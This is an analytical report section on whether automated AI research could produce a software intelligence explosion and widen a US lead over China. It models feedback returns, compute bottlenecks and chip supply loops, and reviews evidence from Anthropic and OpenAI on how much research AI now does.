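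A law against remote use of American chips would help show whether Alibaba and ByteDance stay close to the frontier through access to chips or through copying, because rented chips, unlike those smuggled into China, can be cut off immediately. If they rely on access to chips, their next flagship models should be late or weaker than expected, while laboratories that train inside China carry on as before. If they rely on copying and can find enough chips in China for the training run, their lag should hardly change.

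## How could AI-assisted research widen a lead, and when would it not?

If both sides benefit equally from software progress, having eleven times as many chips keeps the US only a year or two ahead. For the lead to grow, American software would have to improve faster than Chinese software and keep doing so. AI-assisted research might make this happen, since better software makes AI better at research, and that AI can then improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, and the leader runs out of easy ideas before the follower does. Whether a lead widens depends on which effect is stronger, how many chips each side has, and how much the follower can copy.

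### Feedback and diminishing returns

Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the two effects with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in 1.5 months. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

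Economists express the same idea with an equation that Charles Jones developed for technology in general. Let S be the level of software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let R be the research effort. Then

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β).

The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, given that they partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate.

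While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, R is proportional to S times C, where C is the compute that runs them. The equation becomes

growth rate of S = a · C^λ · S^(λ−β).

Better software speeds up research by adding AI researchers, but slows it down by using up ideas. The ratio r = λ/β compares the strength of the first effect, λ, with that of the second, β. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates even with no added chips. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate, and if r is less than 1, that rate falls. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25. Once software is four times as good, it improves about 15% faster than before. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83 and software improves about 13% more slowly than before. When two sides have equal chips and do separate research, a lead makes the leader improve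 faster only if r is greater than 1.

Small differences in r matter a great deal over many doublings. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI has just taken over all AI research and that software doubles in the first month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. (Both examples ignore duplicated work, so λ is 1.)

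Even the slow example is fast by present standards, because automation would give research an initial speedup whatever r is, and r determines what happens after that. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time research is automated, the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. They guess that software efficiency would then double every one or two months, instead of about every six.

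### Estimates of r

On the steady path the equation describes, r is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI's work on particular kinds of software. The central estimates of r were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning and scheduling), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that better ways of using trained models might double r and that entirely new abilities might double it again, so they guessed a value between 1 and 4. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in a purely software explosion would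 lack the growing supply of chips that past researchers had for experiments. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that the supply of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. Later work has more data on language models but has not settled whether r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call the evidence preliminary.

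Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a lower figure, 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that AI software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The 95% range for the 1.07 figure is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

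The result also depends on counting only people as research effort. Companies' supply of chips has grown even faster than their staff, about 3.3-fold a year according to a figure in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If chips and staff each counted for half of research effort, effort would have grown about 2.8-fold a year. Tadepalli's estimate of r would then fall to about 0.9, below the threshold.

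Tadepalli also objects to measuring software with a single number. The simple equation implies that enough poor researchers can replace any good one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without new capabilities, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research, and without greater efficiency, a fixed number of automated researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

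Capability seems to be the easier condition to meet. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the necessary 1. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated combinations of inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the percentage depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

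Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger. Training time could weaken it further. A large run can take three months or more, and faster research helps less if each new generation of AI still takes that long to train. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided r stayed above 1 after accounting for the efficiency gains used to shorten runs.

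### Three illustrations

The equation describes one laboratory or country at a time. Applying it to both a leader and a follower shows what would have to be true for a lead to grow. The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, and all assume that AI systems do all the research and that each side's stock of chips stays fixed.

In case 1, the leader and follower have equal chips, and the follower makes the same progress six months later. If software doubles in quality every six months, the leader's is twice as good as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as good. The lag is six months either way, as with the two cars in Kokotajlo's corrected argument. If the leader's software then stops improving, the follower catches up six months later.

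With r at 0.7, the gap shrinks even without a limit on progress. Suppose the leader automates its research first and its software doubles in the first month, as in Eth and Davidson's example. After six months, when the follower automates, the leader's software is about 14 times as good as the follower's. Six months later, it is 3.3 times as good, because the follower is now making the fast early doublings while the leader has slowed down.

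If r were 3, the leader would go through the whole explosion in less than three months, and the follower would not begin its own until six months after the leader began. The gap between them would be enormous by then, but the follower would reach the same limits within nine months of the leader's start, unless the leader had used the interval to stop it.

If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can make the model run at most twice as fast. Progress may also plateau well before it reaches a physical limit like this. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which would cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation needed to run a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the model would still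 need half as much as before, and progress would stop until someone improved the other process. A leader could gain a twofold advantage from such a spurt and lose it once the follower went through the same one.

In case 2, both sides start with the same software, but the follower has one eleventh of the leader's compute, as in Anthropic's forecast. In the equation, the speed of progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is compute. If λ is 0.5, the follower is slower by a factor of √11, or about 3.3, at every level of software. It needs about 40 months to match the leader's first 12 months of progress, a lag of 28 months. It reaches the leader's two-year level 56 months late.

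The lag grows in this case because each side has to discover everything for itself. In the earlier calculation about chips, it stayed fixed because both sides shared their software. The factor of 3.3 does not depend on r, so a side with more chips extends its lead even if its progress is slowing. This requires a continuing advantage in chips and complete secrecy, but not an intelligence explosion.

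The result is sensitive to both the compute ratio and λ. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading American project has at most twice the compute of China's. At twice the compute, the follower would need 17 months to match 12 months of the leader's progress. If the leader had eleven times the compute, the follower would need 132 months if no work were duplicated (λ = 1), but 22 months if λ were 0.25.

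A strong explosion would also limit how long the lag could become. With λ at 0.5, r at 3 and a first doubling of one month, the leader would reach the limits of its software in about five months and the follower in about 16, so the lag could never exceed about 11 months. Compared with slower progress, an explosion would produce a shorter lag but a much larger gap in capability while it lasted.

**Case 3: unequal chips and one copy.** The follower copies the leader's software once, for example by theft, and then has to improve it alone. The two sides' software is equally good on the day of the copy, but the follower still has one eleventh of the compute and improves its software 3.3 times more slowly. If r is 1 and the leader's software doubles in quality every six months, after a year it is four times as good and the follower's is 1.5 times as good, a 2.6-fold gap. If the leader's software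 doubles every month, the gap reaches 18-fold in six months.

The follower could keep the gap small by copying the leader's software once during each doubling. The leader's software would then never be more than about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. That means copying every six months at the slower pace and every month at the faster one, so faster progress would protect the leader against followers who need a fixed amount of time to copy. Copying also wouldn't give the follower more chips, so even on the day of the theft, the leader could run eleven times as many AI researchers as the follower.

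If two sides have equal chips and their software improves exponentially at the same rate, the leader's software stays better by the same multiple. That multiple grows only if r stays above 1, and even then the follower does not fall further behind in time. The exponential progress that Amadori and colleagues describe therefore does not by itself support the dominance doctrine's claim that, once AI does the research, any gap must keep growing until it is insurmountable.

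With unequal chips, the lag grows only while the follower has fewer chips and cannot copy the leader. In all three cases, the follower eventually reaches every level the leader has reached, so the lead is not insurmountable. An insurmountable lead would require something the equation leaves out, such as the leader using its temporary superiority to stop the follower's research.

A large lead in AI research may not bring an equally large lead in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. An AI system can check within hours whether a change makes a program faster, and learn from the result. In biology, Chan and colleagues point out, it might have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. The leader's algorithms could therefore improve quickly while its medicine or weapons engineering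 improved much more gradually, leaving the follower less far behind in those fields than in AI research.

### Do experiments need compute that researchers cannot replace?

In the equation, research effort consists only of AI researchers and the chips that run them, but in practice they also need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million brilliant AI researchers but only enough spare compute for ten large experiments, most of the researchers might have little to do.

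Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, better planning can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is zero, every idea needs a fixed number of experiments, and extra researchers don't help without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. The table gives these conditions in the notation used here, where γ is the share of the research budget spent on compute.

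| Substitution between researchers and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ greater than 1) | r greater than 1 |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1) | r × (1 − γ) greater than 1 |
| Hard (σ less than 1) | β less than 0 |

In the intermediate case, a laboratory that spends half its research budget on compute would need r above 2, which is higher than most estimates. The last condition, β below zero, is the most demanding. Each discovery would make the next one easier, and human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

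Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If substitution is easy, a laboratory should buy more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu compared wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and research compute, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that substitution is easy and an explosion is possible.

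They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models themselves, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would rule out an explosion for any positive β. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their size became more expensive, even though each calculation became much cheaper.

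Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That is nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, rather than a third as much, though the definitions may differ.

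Eth and Davidson had raised the objection themselves some months earlier, and they suggest several ways around it. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI systems could choose experiments more carefully, fix mistakes before starting and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts for a trained model. Laboratories can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

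More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips only if the experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that doubles the efficiency of an experiment also doubles the efficiency of the final training run. If the laboratory uses that gain to train a more capable model, and the next experiment has to match that model, it can run no more experiments than before. The main disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments will continue to predict what works in much larger models. Eth and Davidson also concede that earlier researchers may have found so many improvements because each increase in compute let them try methods that had been impossible to test before. With a fixed supply of chips, those easy discoveries would run out.

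The later papers leave the question open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model, so the 49% figure covers only combinations in which a shortage of compute for experiments does not limit research.

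### What this means for a lead in chips

Amodei's argument depends on chips being decisive and on AI research compounding, but these two conditions are in tension. If AI researchers can make rapid progress without additional chips, a follower with a modest stock can do so too, and a lead in chips matters less. If progress depends on huge experiments, a shortage of chips slows the follower but also limits the leader, whose research is then less likely to accelerate.

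The conflict is only partial, because automated AI researchers run on chips. A software explosion needs no additional chips once it has started, but it goes faster with a larger stock, as in the second case. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), another Forethought paper, concludes that whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can move faster and get further first. Export controls therefore matter most in the years before automation. If the explosion then takes a few months, chips that China buys or makes afterwards will arrive too late to affect who first reaches the limits of software improvement, though they could still help China use whatever software it has.

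If compute for experiments is the limiting factor, a chip lead could sustain a software lead for many years without an explosion. Suppose research effort depends on chips alone, r is 1, and neither side can copy the other. A follower with one eleventh of the chips then falls behind until the leader's software is about eleven times as good, after which the gap stops growing. This gap depends on the chip shortage, whereas Amodei's argument requires compounding research to preserve the lead after the shortage ends. Copying would also help the follower more in this case, since learning the result of an experiment that uses a lot of compute saves it from running the experiment itself.

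The leader therefore benefits most when AI researchers can replace enough experiments for progress to accelerate, but the number of chips still has a large effect on the speed of progress. In the equation, a λ close to 1 helps with both, because extra AI researchers then duplicate little of each other's work. Tadepalli's figures can't show whether λ is close to 1. They determine only the ratio of λ to β, and two worlds with the same r can have very different values of λ. With eleven times as many chips, the leader might be eleven times as fast in one world and less than twice as fast in the other.

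### Chip design and chip production

AI could also help design better chips, and robots could eventually help build more of them. Davidson and colleagues call these the chip technology and chip production feedback loops. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies already have data on their own work. Chip design would follow, then production, which also involves mining, construction and running factories.

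The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate as the loops are added together. The estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

| Loops in operation | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Countries most likely to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | about 50% | US |
| Software and chip technology | Making a stock of new chips: many months | about 75% | US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
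| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building chip factories: years | about 90% | US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and others |

The feedback loop that could start soonest favours the US, which has most of the world's AI compute and most of the leading developers. A loop in chip technology would give American allies more influence, because their companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Export controls are likely to help the leader at this stage. An AI system in China could design an excellent chip, but Chinese factories could not make it if it required extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

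Davidson and colleagues expect chip production, by contrast, to favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. The case for acceleration is also simpler than for software. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster still. China therefore has its best chance of competing in the loop most likely to accelerate.

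Revenue creates another feedback loop, which does not have to wait for robots. Cunningham and colleagues argue that better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better models. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The loop favours companies that have the most customers and can turn their income into chips. Export controls weaken it for Chinese companies, because extra revenue is less useful when they cannot legally buy the best chips. But the controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, so the same revenue may help finance a domestic chip supply.

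How long a software lead would matter depends on the order and size of these stages. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, but they also describe a "bumpy" scenario in which it improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows. Progress would later resume gradually, through better chips and more factories. A follower six months behind on the same path would reach the software plateau six months after the leader, probably long before either side had built many new factories. The two sides would then begin the industrial stage with nearly equal software, and the US could no longer rely on its early lead to offset China's manufacturing advantage.

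## Is AI research speeding itself up yet, and on which side?

AI systems already do much of the work at the leading American laboratories, but there is far less evidence that they have sped up overall AI progress. People often confuse three quantities: the share of research work that AI does, how much it speeds up particular tasks, and how much it speeds up AI progress overall. Only faster overall progress can widen a lead, and only if the follower speeds up less.

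Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. The rest goes on choosing the question, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. An AI system then takes over the coding and does it ten times as fast. AI now writes all the code, but the project still takes 64 hours, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours of other work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

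1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Faster projects may add even less to overall progress. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, the extra experiments have to wait.

### How much of the work AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run programs by itself. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and people did not write all of the remaining code.

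The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have spent those four years, the fixes were useful but did not save four years of research time.

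Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. As Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

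According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, so Anthropic's own product graded Anthropic's use of it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could provide a check.

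Even if every grade is right, the jump from under 1% to 26% could overstate how much more useful Claude became, because an index with a threshold can rise suddenly when many tasks are just below it. If Claude could already do most of a task in February but needed frequent direction, a modest improvement would be enough to move that task from AL3 to AL4. The time saved might be small, especially if the supervisor has to check the result carefully.

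OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend a day on something a person would have done in an hour, or would have known was not worth doing.

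OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type had grown since January, particularly technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. At both companies, people still decide what to work on and which results to believe.

### How much faster AI makes research tasks

The largest measured speed-ups are in tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

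The possible speedup depends on how wasteful the starting program was, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the programs that train frontier models, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic says the useful comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same task. That comparison shows very rapid improvement at one part of research.

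For ordinary work, most of the evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to two times. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which AI tools reduced programmers' productivity, but the models have improved so much since then that it gives little idea of today's gains.

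METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. But the March poll also relied on people's estimates, and polling more people would not remove a bias they share.

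OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might take a minute, or most of an afternoon if someone had to find out what had gone wrong, so the agents may have saved a lot of time or only a little.

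### Can AI choose what to research?

An AI assistant can speed up research only to a limited extent if a person has to choose every question. To test whether Claude was getting better at such choices, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

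The researcher had chosen badly at those moments. At another 127 where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

An outside group tested an AI agent on something closer to a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for chips, and web access to produce its own paper on each question. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

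The agents did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had begun with ideas much like the human authors' ideas, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time left and more than half of their model credit unspent.

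Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, they got similar results, so the failures are unlikely to come only from how they set up Claude. Newer models may do better, and they plan to test some of them.

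In a more favourable example, Anthropic's agents worked on a problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether they were getting closer. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score and had to decide what would count as an answer. The method from Anthropic's project didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

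How much this weakness matters depends on what usually holds AI research back. Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions takes up only 5% of researchers' work and AI makes the rest almost instant, then by Amdahl's law they could work about 20 times faster. But that calculation leaves out the months of useless experiments that a good choice of direction can save. A laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments gains much less if it picks them badly.

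### Has AI progress as a whole sped up?

Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This is evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Laboratories have also been adding chips and staff quickly, and both would speed up progress without any help from AI.

Anthropic's own examples do not suggest that the change began with AI-assisted research. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Claude Code came out at the end of the first year, so these models improved faster before Claude was writing much of Anthropic's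 code. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and the second year might have been slower still without AI's help.

Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on abilities and risks released with the model in September 2026. There could still be a smaller effect, such as a 50% speed-up, which would be important over several years. OpenAI says its agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had considerably more compute than in 2025.

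Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff or chips. In this feedback loop, better software makes a model more capable, a more capable model increases research effort, and the extra effort produces better software. They multiply the strengths of these three links, and if the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating.

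They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The ratio r from the previous section links research effort to software efficiency. They assume that both have tripled each year, so r is 1 and doubling research effort doubles software efficiency. The loop is then strong enough if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point.

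To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear advantage at the start, and for the end they use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the software would raise research effort by only about half, and the acceleration would fade.

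The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The 9% is based on counting a fourfold rise in output per person as a fourfold rise in total research effort, but research also needs chips for experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort, the gain falls to about 3% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold each year. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. The 9% is also an average, so the latest gain could be higher. If the second of the two doublings in a fourfold rise came with the last four of the 16 points, the latest gain would be about 19% per point.

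The table compares these cases. Only the first is the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues; the others change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 9% | 15% | 0.6 |
| People's work is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.2 |
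| Half of the uplift came with the last four points | 19% | 15% | 1.1 |

In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The table also gives reason for caution. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress faster. At a strength of 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, and together they add up to 2.5 times the original improvement. As long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, software progress in the model would eventually become about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. At a strength of 0.2, it would become only a quarter faster. Anthropic has seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so the loop probably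 either has a strength below 0.6 or has not yet had its full effect.

### Does the loop run only in America?

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the studies measured research automation at a Chinese laboratory. This evidence therefore cannot show that AI is speeding up research only at American laboratories.

Chinese laboratories at least have models good enough to help with AI research. If their best models trail American ones by four to eight months, the models they have in October 2026 are about as good as American models were between February and June. During those months, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain and Claude's share of the company's code passed 80%. Chinese models should give their makers similar help unless they are especially weak at research. They may well be somewhat weaker at it than their general scores suggest, because Kimi K3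 did much worse than American models on long, difficult hacking tasks, and research also involves long, difficult work.

The estimates above give a rough sense of how much research effort is lost by using weaker assistants. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. If each point raises research effort by 9%, an eight-point lead doubles it. If each point adds 3%, the lead raises it by about 27%. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the uncertainty about their 9% figure applies to it too. They do warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies or states could lead to a large gap in their AI's abilities.

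The leader's better AI assistants do not by themselves lengthen the follower's lag, because the follower will have equally good ones when it reaches the leader's present level. The lag grows only if the follower gets less out of assistants of the same quality.

A shortage of chips could limit how much a laboratory gains from AI-assisted research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Laboratories are increasingly using chips for work that people used to do, so a country can no longer make up for a shortage of chips just by hiring more good engineers. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had as many researchers as OpenAI and equally good agents, but only enough chips to run a quarter as many agents per researcher. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would get 4.1 days of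 work per researcher per day, including the researcher's own, and the Chinese laboratory would get about 1.8. An agent's day is probably worth much less, so the real difference would be smaller, but it would grow as agents improved.

A small laboratory could also struggle to afford this much AI help. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI work a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. With the same pattern of use, 300 researchers would use at least $70 million of AI work in 250 working days, about two-thirds of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. The same help might cost a Chinese laboratory a fraction of this, because a laboratory running its own model would pay only for chips and electricity, and Chinese developers charge far less for their models than American ones do.

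Chinese researchers could avoid the disadvantage of weaker assistants by using American ones. An engineer in Beijing with access to the latest Claude would have nearly the same help as one at Anthropic, except for models that Anthropic keeps internal or shares only with selected partners. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude may be a sign of distillation, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot's engineers use Claude to write code or plan experiments. If they do, some of the acceleration that Anthropic reports is also available to its competitors.

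### What would show that the loop is widening the lead?

The most direct sign that AI is speeding up American research more than Chinese research would be a Chinese lag that keeps growing on tests no laboratory has trained for, while the two sides' relative stocks of chips stay the same. For example, Chinese models might take six months to match one American model, eight months to match the next and ten to match the one after that. In UK AISI's hacking tests, however, the lag of open-weight models shortened between 2025 and mid-2026.

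A growing lag would not be proof on its own, because better enforcement of chip controls or stronger defences against distillation could also produce it. It might also appear only well after AI research has begun to speed itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI research. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, much as each infected person infects more than one other. An epidemic can pass that point while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise pass it before anyone sees an acceleration. Other causes can also drive rapid progress while the number is below 1.

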